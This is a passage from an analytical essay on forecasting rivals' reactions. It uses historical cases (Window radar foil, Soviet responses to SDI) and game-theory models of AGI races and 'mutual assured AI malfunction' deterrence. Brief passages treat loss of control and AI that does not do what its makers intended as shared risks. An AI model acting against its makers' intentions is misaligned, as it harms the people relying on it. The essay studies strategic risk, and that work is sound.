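Holtzendorff also assumed that Germany would be exhausted if it waited. Two months after the campaign began, the Russian Empire collapsed, which greatly improved Germany's position just as the United States was about to enter the war. Nobody could have relied on that in January, but comparing the campaign with waiting required a range of outcomes for both, and Holtzendorff considered only one for waiting.

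### Window and Düppel

In the Second World War, British planners worried instead that Germany would adapt too quickly. "Window" was the British code name for strips of metal-coated paper that bombers dropped to fill radar screens with false echoes. A strip reflects best when its length is about half the radar's wavelength. The German Würzburg radar, which aimed anti-aircraft guns and guided night fighters, had a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so strips about 27 centimetres long could jam it.

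The scientist R. V. Jones had suggested Window in 1937, and British trials in early 1942 showed that it worked. The chiefs of the armed forces were ready to let bombers use it that spring, but then withdrew permission. Those who argued for waiting assumed that if Britain used Window, Germany would copy it and bomb British cities again.

There was decent evidence for this. Window was very easy to copy, since the first raid would leave large quantities of it in German fields. British night fighters and guns depended on radar, and trials later in 1942 showed that the strips badly disrupted the fighters' radar sets, including new ones. Germany had just resumed heavy raids on English towns. Supporters of Window replied that Germany might already know the principle, and that Britain would gain more than it lost because it was now dropping far more bombs than it received.

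Germany already knew, because its engineers had tested their own foil, Düppel, and found that it could blind German radar. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, stopped the work and imposed strict secrecy because he feared that the British would find out and copy it. Britain was keeping its own foil secret for fear that Germany would copy it.

Britain could not keep the idea secret from Germany, but its restraint probably did delay German use, since Göring held back as long as Britain did. In the testable form described earlier, Germany was much less likely to use foil within a year if Britain withheld it than if Britain deployed it. The British correctly assumed that withholding foil would delay German use, but they expected the delay to come from German ignorance, when it came from Göring's fear. This mutual restraint also depended heavily on luck. Japanese aircraft seem to have dropped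 foil against American radar in the Solomon Islands by the spring of 1943, and either Britain or Germany could have drawn its own conclusions from that.

Churchill settled the question at a meeting in late June 1943. By then most German bombers were busy in Russia and the Mediterranean, while Britain's bomber force had grown and was losing large numbers of aircraft. In his memoir *Most Secret War*, Jones recalls that Trafford Leigh-Mallory, the head of Fighter Command, accepted the risk to his defences because saving bomber crews mattered more. The air force then waited until the Allies had landed in Sicily, because German foil could have jammed the radar protecting the invasion fleet.

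Bombers first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July. The four British raids in this series, one of which started a firestorm, killed roughly 40,000 people. Bomber losses fell sharply, then rose again.

| Raids | Flights | Bombers lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against the Ruhr, March to July 1943, before Window | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
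| Hamburg, 27–28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29–30 July | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| Hamburg, 2–3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| Campaign against Berlin, November 1943 to March 1944 | 20,224 | 1,047 | 5.2% |
| Nuremberg, 30–31 March 1944 | 795 | 95 | 11.9% |

At the Ruhr loss rate, the RAF would have lost about 37 bombers in the first Hamburg raid instead of 12. The later losses had several causes. A thunderstorm brought down some of the bombers on 2 August, and Berlin was a much longer flight than the Ruhr. Losses over Berlin might have been even higher without Window. But the German defences clearly recovered within months.

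The Germans recovered by countering Window, the radar-jamming foil dropped by British bombers. Before Hamburg, each German night fighter patrolled its own zone while a ground controller steered it by Würzburg radar. When the foil jammed the radar, the Germans sent single-engined fighters over the burning target, where pilots could see bombers against the light. They also freed other fighters from their zones and used a running radio commentary to direct them into the stream of bombers. By early 1944 many night fighters carried a new radar, the SN-2, which used a wavelength of more than three metres, so the existing strips had little effect on it. Britain did not learn how the SN-2 worked until July 1944, when a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake.

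Germany also copied Window, as the British had forecast. Its bombers dropped their version, Düppel, over England on 7 October 1943, about eleven weeks after Hamburg, and used it more heavily in raids on London early in 1944. These raids did far less damage than the planners of 1942 had feared, because Germany had few bombers left to send. The British debate had concentrated on copying, but new German radar and tactics did much more harm to British crews than Düppel did to British cities.

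It is hard to say whether the delay was a mistake. Window's full benefit lasted only weeks or months before the defences adapted, so it made sense to use it when Britain had many bombers in the air. In 1942 the force was much smaller, and Germany could still do serious harm to English towns. The argument for waiting was weaker by the spring of 1943. The German bomber force in the west was already weak, and Bomber Command lost 872 aircraft, most with crews of seven, in the campaign against the Ruhr.

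Britain also needed its own counter to foil in case Germany copied the tactic, but it used foil over Hamburg several months before its best counter was ready. That counter, an American-built night-fighter radar the British called AI Mark X, worked much better in the presence of foil but reached British squadrons only around the end of 1943. Going ahead without it was safe enough because the German bomber force was weak, which intelligence officers could have checked at any point in 1943. If the decision had depended from the start on the strength of that force, rather than on whether Germany would copy foil, Churchill might have held his meeting earlier.

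### The action-reaction dispute

Window had a clear starting date, so there is little doubt that the German changes that followed were mostly a response to it. Causes were harder to identify in the Cold War because both sides were always building weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued in a 1967 speech that a build-up on either side necessarily triggers a reaction on the other, a view known as action-reaction. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied in 1974 that American officials had usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, which did not fit the idea of a race driven by exaggerated fears.

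The Soviet government claimed that it had never been the first to develop a new type of weapon and had only responded to American ones. The National Intelligence Council's *The Strategic Weapons Spiral* (1983), a secret memorandum, tested this claim. The council, which produces joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, listed American strategic weapons under development and the Soviet weapon most like each one. It then estimated when the Soviet leadership had decided to develop each Soviet weapon and compared that date with the start of the programme for its American counterpart. The council could estimate the decision dates because Soviet weapons development followed a rigid, orderly process.

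Work on the Soviet Typhoon submarine and its missile, the Blackjack bomber and the long-range cruise missile probably started after work on their American counterparts, so they could have been responses. Work on the SS-X-24 missile and the planned successor to the Typhoon's missile started before work on the American MX and D-5 missiles, to which they were supposedly responses. The dates for a modified SS-20 missile were too uncertain to show whether it was a response to the American Pershing II, and the agencies disagreed about it. At least ten other Soviet missiles under development had no American counterpart.

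The National Intelligence Council acknowledges in a footnote that such comparisons often cannot show whether an American programme caused a Soviet one. The fact that a Soviet programme started later is only weak evidence that it was a response. The analysts did not know how long Soviet officials had been considering the Typhoon submarine or the Blackjack bomber before the formal decision, and thought the Soviet military could have justified both even if the United States had built nothing similar.

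An earlier start also doesn't prove that a Soviet project was independent. The same memorandum reports that Soviet designers knew about most American programmes at a very early stage, so they could have responded to an American idea before the American programme began. Soviet missiles with no American counterpart refute the claim that the Soviet Union only copied, but they could still have been responses to American weapons, because a state often counters a weapon by building something quite different. The memorandum could not test this possibility because it left out the cycle of countermeasures in both sides' weapons design.

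The memorandum also had a political purpose, since the council believed that Soviet claims about the arms race were helping Moscow obstruct American weapons. That is no reason to reject its dates. But it also says that action-reaction clearly operates at the level of grand strategy, and that each side's defences are reactions to the other's offensive weapons. The dates are evidence against the Soviet claim that every Soviet programme was a response, but they don't show how many were.

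### Forecasts of the Soviet response to SDI

Internal records are much better evidence of why a government started a programme than dates are, and some have since appeared for the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). President Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would look for a way to stop nuclear missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. His administration argued that the prospect of such a defence would make the Soviet Union's large missiles less valuable and discourage it from building more. Supporters also thought the programme would move the competition into technologies in which the United States was ahead. *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* (Huber, 1985), a Heritage Foundation paper, presented the supporters' case that critics greatly exaggerated what Soviet countermeasures could do.

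Intelligence analysts studied the likely Soviet response only after the speech. The National Intelligence Council's *Possible Soviet Responses to the U.S. Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983) followed within six months. It warned that the cost of adding advanced new systems to existing Soviet plans would put substantial extra pressure on the Soviet economy.

Thomson (2000), in *Re*, an internet newsgroup thread, recalls writing the assessment's lines about the economy as a technical analyst on the small team that drafted it. He meant them as placeholders and asked the economic analysts for something better, but none of them was willing to provide it, and his placeholders became the agreed judgment of the intelligence agencies. He adds that anyone who had suggested even a tiny chance of Soviet collapse in those years would have been dismissed as a crank, and that the assessment discussed what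 the Soviet Union would do from 2005 onward. This is one person's informal recollection after seventeen years, but it shows how a guess can end up being treated as a finding.

RAND, a research institute, began advising US Air Force intelligence on the same question in early 1985. It looked at what worried Soviet leaders about SDI, what responses they had threatened, and which political and economic limits would shape their choice. In *Possible Soviet Responses to the Strategic Defense Initiative*, Lewis (1986) sorted the Soviet options by purpose: stopping the programme, getting around the defence, building a Soviet defence, or neutralising the American one. Lewis expected a mix that would change over time. This was a useful checklist for planners, but it was almost impossible to refute as a forecast because nearly anything the Soviet Union did would fit it.

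The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) estimated the cost and timing of possible Soviet responses to an American missile defence. Overwhelming the defence with extra missiles would cost about 73 billion roubles over ten years, roughly double what the analysts otherwise expected the Soviet Union to spend on those missiles. Bypassing it with bombers and cruise missiles would cost about 33 billion. Interceptors to destroy American satellites would cost from under 10 billion to about 25 billion, and a ground-based Soviet missile defence about 50 billion. A limited response would hardly affect the Soviet economy, but a large one would compete for scarce electronics with Mikhail Gorbachev's plan to modernise industry.

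The CIA forecast the timing of Soviet weapons programs but stressed that it was not predicting which forces the Soviet Union would choose. It had seen more research but no major new weapons purchases, and thought Soviet leaders meant to postpone such purchases until at least the 1991–95 five-year plan. It thought modified weapons could then appear three to five years after work on them began, and entirely new ones only after 2000.

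### What the Soviet records show

Podvig (2013) reconstructs the Soviet response to SDI from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. In 1983 and 1984, SDI had little effect on Soviet weapons decisions. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of lasers and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000, and military studies were also sceptical.

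The defence industry continued anyway, and in July 1985 the leadership approved two large research and development programmes it had proposed. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, and SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The programmes were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed to deploy a layered defence, but the decision did not commit it to deploying one. Most of the projects were older than SDI. The industry had included nearly every Soviet space project, even the Mir space station, probably to secure funding.

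The programmes were secret. In December 1985, five months after the programmes were approved, Soviet officials told reporters that the Soviet Union planned no "Star Wars" research of its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*.

Soviet priorities changed after Gorbachev and Reagan failed to agree on SDI at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Two days later the Soviet leadership asked for faster work on countermeasures, and in July 1987 the military and industry presented two programmes. They included engines that burned for a shorter time, missiles that rotated to reduce laser damage, decoys, manoeuvring warheads, and weapons to destroy American satellites. Most of this used proven technology and was fairly cheap. The industry's showpiece, a test spacecraft for an anti-satellite laser, had become an embarrassment to Soviet negotiators. Officials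 cancelled most of its experiments, a software error kept it from reaching orbit in May 1987, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

The American forecasts can now be compared with this record.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| The prospect of a defence will discourage the Soviet Union from investing in missiles (Reagan administration) | Wrong: it started several programmes to help its missiles get through |
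| The Soviet Union will combine several kinds of response (Lewis, CIA) | Right, but very few outcomes would have made it wrong |
| No major new purchases before the 1991–95 plan (CIA) | Right, although arms control and then the Soviet collapse overtook the plan |
| A large response will put heavy pressure on the Soviet economy (National Intelligence Council, CIA) | Untested: the Soviet Union never attempted one |
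| Moscow will insist on clear limits on SDI before it signs a treaty to cut long-range missiles (CIA) | Wrong: it signed such a treaty in 1991 without them |

In November 1987, the CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* said there was a strong consensus among Soviet leaders that they needed large numbers of missiles as insurance against SDI, and no prospect of this changing in the foreseeable future. But at the Washington summit the following month, according to Podvig, Soviet negotiators effectively dropped the issue. When the Soviet Union signed the treaty on long-range missiles in July 1991, it stated only that it might withdraw if the United States abandoned the existing treaty on missile defence.

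A footnote in the CIA paper records a minority view that came closer. It held that SDI faced so much opposition in Congress and among the public that Moscow would not need to insist on clear limits. Another reason, according to Podvig, is that the countermeasures of July 1987 had convinced Soviet leaders that they could defeat the defence if the United States ever built it. The CIA's analysts believed that the Soviet response so far consisted only of more money for research, and they had no way of knowing how confident that research had made Soviet leaders.

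They had come close to the explanation, though. The agency's longer paper reported that Soviet studies begun soon after Reagan's speech had found it quicker, easier and less risky to counter SDI than to imitate it. A forecaster who relied on those studies would have predicted countermeasures. That would have looked wrong in the summer of 1985, when the Soviet Union approved its own version of SDI, but right two years later. Expert advice was a poor guide to the first Soviet decision because the defence industry had other interests, but it became a better guide once the political leaders followed the issue more closely.

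The records also allow a better test of action-reaction than start dates alone. The Soviet Union decided to develop Kontakt, an anti-satellite missile launched from an aircraft, two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon in 1984. Podvig considers it a clear response to that weapon, not to SDI. Congress halted the American tests in 1985, but Soviet work on Kontakt continued until at least 1989. The evidence of a reaction is weaker for the Soviet space laser, which dated from 1976. SDI probably made it easier to get money for the laser, but no document shows that SDI caused its acceleration in 1984.

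Some responses to SDI outlasted the programme. In 1990, Soviet engineers tested a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to newer American defence plans. A forecast that ended with the Cold War would have missed the 2004 test.

People still disagree about how SDI affected the Soviet Union. Some supporters believe it forced Soviet leaders into concessions or helped to bankrupt the country. Podvig finds no evidence of a substantial extra economic burden, since the expensive projects already existed and most of the new ones stayed on paper. He thinks SDI mainly hindered arms control and strengthened the Soviet officials who favoured confrontation. Thomson also doubts that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, but suspects that it badly damaged Soviet morale. The papers of one defence-industry adviser are good evidence about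 weapons programmes but much weaker evidence about morale.

### Which forecasts people remember

Counting cases like these doesn't show how often governments misjudge their rivals, because historians are more likely to write about failures. They write about the submarine memorandum because it helped to lose a war. Suppose that 80 of 100 forecasts were right, and that historians wrote about ten of the failures and only one of the successes. A reader of those histories would conclude that about 90% of forecasts fail, when only 20% did.

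Correct forecasts tend to become well known when people ignore them, as happened with the 1964 SIGMA wargames on Vietnam. The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by scientists on the American atomic bomb project, predicted that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. It tested one in August 1949. If Groves had left the only forecast, the case would look like more proof that nobody can predict a rival.

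Forecasts that lead a government to withhold a capability are even harder to study, because the response they predicted is never triggered. Window is a rare exception because Britain first withheld it and then used it, and both sides' files became available after the war.

A fairer sample would include every forecast of a rival's reaction from one series of documents over a fixed period, with the series and period chosen before anyone looked up the results. The American intelligence estimates of the 1980s would be a good place to start, because many of them are now public. Researchers would have to decide which outcomes each forecast ruled out, and count vague forecasts like the RAND checklist as untestable rather than correct. Even this sample would be biased if officials released some estimates sooner than others.

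The past cases also involve physical weapons, which take time to build. The Soviet Union planned its weapons in five-year periods, and Germany had to fit its new radar to night fighters one aircraft at a time. Window is the closest to software, because anyone who picked up a strip had the design. Yet even Germany, which had already tested its own foil, took eleven weeks after Hamburg to use it over England. A state that steals the weights of an AI model can have it running within days if it has enough suitable chips. Britain knew after Hamburg to watch for German foil and could improve its defences in the meantime, but the developer of a stolen model might not know about the theft, and so might not know to prepare.

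## What game theory can and cannot establish

Holtzendorff worked out how much shipping Britain would lose, but not how Britain would respond. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which the other side also makes choices. To build a model, an analyst lists the players, their options, and what each player knows when it chooses. The analyst then assigns each player a payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how good or bad the result would be for that player. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

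### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to deploy the cyber model, and one rival could deploy something similar. The developer's payoffs, invented for illustration, are:

| | Rival deploys | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer deploys | −4 | 6 |
| Developer holds back | −5 | 0 |

The rival deploys with probability p if the developer deploys, and with probability q if the developer holds back. On average, deploying is worth 6(1 − p) − 4p, or 6 − 10p, to the developer, and holding back is worth −5q.

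If p is 0.8, deploying is worth −2. Holding back is worth −1 if q is 0.2 and −4 if q is 0.8, so it is better than deploying in the first case and worse in the second. A developer that is quite sure how the rival would react to a launch may still not know whether to deploy, because the better choice also depends on what the rival would do if the developer held back.

The two options are equally good when q is 0.4, so restraint is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a rival launch by more than 40 percentage points. The forecast in the first section, 80% after a release and 70% without one, is a drop of only 10 points. The claim that "they will race anyway" means that p and q are equal, in which case deploying is always better with these payoffs.

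The answer depends on the payoffs. If the payoff when both deploy were −8 instead of −4, deploying would be worth −5.2 at p = 0.8, and the developer should hold back even if q were also 0.8.

A game theorist would try to derive p and q from the rival's own payoffs. Suppose those payoffs are the same as the developer's. If the developer launches, the rival gets −4 by deploying and −5 by holding back, so it deploys. If the developer holds back, the rival gets 6 by deploying and 0 by holding back, so it still deploys. Both probabilities are therefore 1. The same reasoning leads the developer to launch, so both companies end up with −4, although they would have had 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected.

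The pessimistic result came from assuming that the rival has the same payoffs as the developer, which is a form of mirror-imaging. If the rival instead expects deploying alone to be worth −1, perhaps because it fears an accident or a lawsuit, it will follow a launch (p = 1) but will not launch first (q = 0), so the developer should hold back.

### Models of a race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies this reasoning to states. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace people on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In the paper's model, built at RAND, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B, which is normally smaller.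 Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below 0.5. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the increase is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The outcome depends on whether c is more or less than 16.

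| Choices | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for the faster country, 34 for the slower | 46 for the faster country, 14 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is 30, they are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by accelerating alone, and so is a mutual race, since a country that slowed down alone would cut its payoff from 30 to 14. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, it should stay at baseline only if it thinks the chance that the other will accelerate is below about 47%.

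An outsider who sees two countries racing cannot tell which of these games they are playing. The difference matters because proof that the other side had slowed down would end the race in the coordination game but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

The model also assumes that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If the second country's acceleration added more than 16 to each side's cost, that country would do better to stay slow even when the other accelerated. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed shared cost among the assumptions that later work could change.

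In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and collect smaller returns from AI in the meantime. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, which can make restraint stable even when c is only 10. Without the smaller returns, a country that cheats gets better odds only if AGI arrives before the other reacts, but it bears the shared cost whenever AGI arrives. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off if the chance of AGI arriving in that gap is below 10/16, or 62.5%. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the other country has nine rounds to notice and respond. This is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification, although the threat to respond must also be believable.

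The model's least realistic feature may be that both countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the risks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. Suppose China thinks that coming second would be worth 80 instead of 20, because it cares more about using AI widely than about inventing it. It would then gain only 4 from accelerating alone, less than the cost of 10, so it would race only if the United States did. An American government that assumed China shared its payoffs would accelerate, China would follow, and the Americans would take this as proof that they had been right. The United States would end up with 50, instead of the 60 it would have had if it had shown restraint.

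*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the basic game both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might produce, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes accumulating risks that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended.

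Repeated play can support restraint in one RAND model and undermine it in another. Both models are about the same two countries, so the difference must come from how the researchers set them up. A policymaker who had read about only one could easily mistake the effect of a modelling choice for a finding about China.

Modellers also disagree about whether greater danger makes states more careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how severe the dangers must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. It also distinguishes the leader, which can pause from a position of strength, from the laggard, which is tempted to cut corners to catch up. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the severity of a disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy AGI.

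The second result is easiest to understand by comparison with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike would disarm the enemy, and D the damage from the war that follows if it does not. Fixed costs aside, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (1 − π)D/π. With an even chance of success the prize must exceed D, and with a 20% chance it must exceed four times D. A worse war therefore makes a strike less attractive, because a nuclear state can stay safe by waiting. In the AGI model, waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so D weighs equally on both options and cancels out. This amounts to assuming that the danger will come whether or not a state waits. If one state's restraint made a rival even slightly more careful, D would affect the decision.

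### When it is dangerous to know more about a rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that better information about rivals can make a race more dangerous.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The teams also have a level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

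Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum skill | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher maximum means that skill counts for more in the race, so a team gains less by cutting corners. Less enmity also reduces the risk. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but either private or public knowledge can be the safer of the two. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take risks, and a disaster can happen only if one of them wins. When everyone's skill is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind.

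*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result with a later model. It finds that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, competitors relax if they learn they are far apart and cut corners if they learn they are close together. In the model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely, but safer in less decisive ones.

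Whether a developer should want a rival's progress to become public therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth, which the developer cannot learn from either model. Developers can hardly stay ignorant of each other's progress anyway, since they can test each other's released AI models. In a collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that the speed of the race is making companies careless. In the terms of these models, Kreps worries about states that overestimate a rival, while Brundage worries about competitors that know they are close.

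### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known claim about how states would respond to a rival's lead in AI comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They argue that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It is a response assumption about preventive action. With an invented probability and time limit, a testable version might read:

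> If State A hands all its AI research over to AI systems, there is an 80% probability that State B will disrupt the project by cyberattack, sabotage or force within six months.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney divide the argument for deterrence into four steps: the first state with superintelligence could dominate the world; China would rather risk war than let the United States do so; the United States would rather limit its AI development than fight that war; and both would therefore hold back. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

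Many critics reject the first step. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, and think it could steal an American model or protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated AI research could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

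The forecast depends more on what leaders believe than on who is right about this. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that fear of a disarming attack could lead a state to strike first even if such an attack were technically impossible. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American security analysts understand the stakes and that one should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert, but without evidence from China, that assumption is mirror-imaging. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that neither side seems to think this way so far. American officials expect to stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which wide use of AI matters as much as the best model. This is some of the most relevant evidence in the debate, though beliefs could change quickly if one country suddenly pulled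 ahead.

State B would also have to notice the project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A state that judged progress by chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only buying chips for an ordinary cloud service.

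Wildeford and Delaney add that AI progress has no clear equivalent of a missile launch, so a state could move gradually towards superintelligence without crossing an obvious line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line, and say that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. That interval gives a rival time to act, but outsiders may find it hard to tell when the line has been crossed. A developer could cross Anthropic's threshold for automating research while people still direct the work, and a foreign intelligence agency might struggle to distinguish that from full automation.

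They also argue that threats can work without exact thresholds. American generals have said they might answer a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how severe it would have to be. Nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack, but like the quiet year in the first section's example, this record is weak evidence that the threat worked.

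Even a state that noticed the project might not dare to attack it. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document raised the possibility of nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. That is a fair reply to critics who expect MAIM to work exactly like nuclear deterrence, but a saboteur would still have to worry about being discovered.

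Suppose successful sabotage requires State B to notice the project, consider it a serious threat, dare to attack and succeed. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of successful sabotage is only 41%.

Even a high chance of sabotage might not deter State A. Mazarr's RAND colleague Iskander Rehman and others object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to State A, and losing the project is worth 0 however it happens. If sabotage has a 90% chance of success, carrying on is worth 1 on average and stopping is worth 0, so State A carries on. The threat deters only if sabotage brings some further loss, such as a wider conflict. That loss needs to be just over 1 if sabotage has a 90% chance of success, but more than 14 if the chance is 41%.

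Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that kept going. Threats against especially risky methods could push it towards safer ones, and protecting its data centres would divert money from research. They still expect a state that foresaw these effects to hold back. The claim that MAIM would be useful even if a state kept going is easier to defend, but it predicts that states will slow down or change methods rather than stop, and observers would need different evidence to check that.

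MAIM is also partly a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney complain that they cannot tell whether it is a prediction of sabotage or advice to prepare for it. Hendrycks and Khoja separate the two more clearly, predicting that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals in any case and recommending agreed warning steps, talks and inspections to make this less dangerous. Critics warn of attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from their proposals. This is true only if states would be just as ready to attack without a doctrine that treats such attacks as legitimate. Mazarr thinks the doctrine itself would create a "hair-trigger balance".

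The two sides expect opposite reactions if data centres are protected. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and to exchange promises with China not to attack each other's projects. He expects this to calm both countries, because neither could expect to gain much by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival may see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

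This disagreement is easier to test than most of the debate, because states can build protected data centres long before anyone has superintelligence. If Mazarr is right, China should show no more interest in attacking American AI projects after the United States hardens them. CNAS recommends an exercise to find out when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That would test only the American side of MAIM, and the players might be bolder than a president would be.

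### Deciding what to find out

A model is most useful for deciding which assumptions are worth testing. In the worked example, with p at 0.8, the developer needs to know only whether q is above or below 0.4. If every plausible estimate of q is between 0.6 and 0.9, more research on q cannot change the decision, and the developer would do better to check its payoffs.

The same model can be used to value the research. Suppose the developer thinks q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Holding back is then worth −2.5 on average and deploying is worth −2, so it deploys. If it could learn the true value of q first, it would hold back half the time for −1 and deploy the other half for −2, an average of −1.5. Perfect information about q is therefore worth 0.5, compared with a payoff of 6 for deploying alone. An imperfect study is worth less, and the loss from delaying the decision by several months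 may exceed its value.

The developer cannot learn from this analysis what q is, or whether being left behind is really worth −5. Those numbers have to come from what rivals have done, what they say, or what people do when they role-play the rivals. Skill at game theory does not seem to make up for missing evidence, since in experiments game theorists have predicted the outcomes of real conflicts little better than novices. A good fit to past events cannot settle the payoffs either, because an analyst who is free to choose them can make almost any behaviour look rational. The two-option models also leave out much of what rivals do. For example, a rival might steal the AI model's weights, or change its own power grid so that the AI model is useless against it, and the payoffs in the worked example cover neither move.

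## Experiments that compare ways of forecasting an opponent's decision

A developer could estimate the two probabilities in the worked example by asking experts or game theorists, or by having people act out the dispute. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then at Victoria University of Wellington, compared these methods on real conflicts whose outcomes he already knew.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes a role-play at Contact Energy, a New Zealand power company that wanted to know how its competitors would behave after the government split up the rest of the state's generators in 1999. Contact's executives played the managers of the competing companies. They behaved so differently from how they thought anyone would or should behave that the company ignored the result. A manager later said that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened and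 that ignoring it had hurt the company.

### The design and the results

For each conflict, participants received a short description, a description of each party's role, and a list of three to six decisions the parties might reach. Most descriptions disguised the parties.

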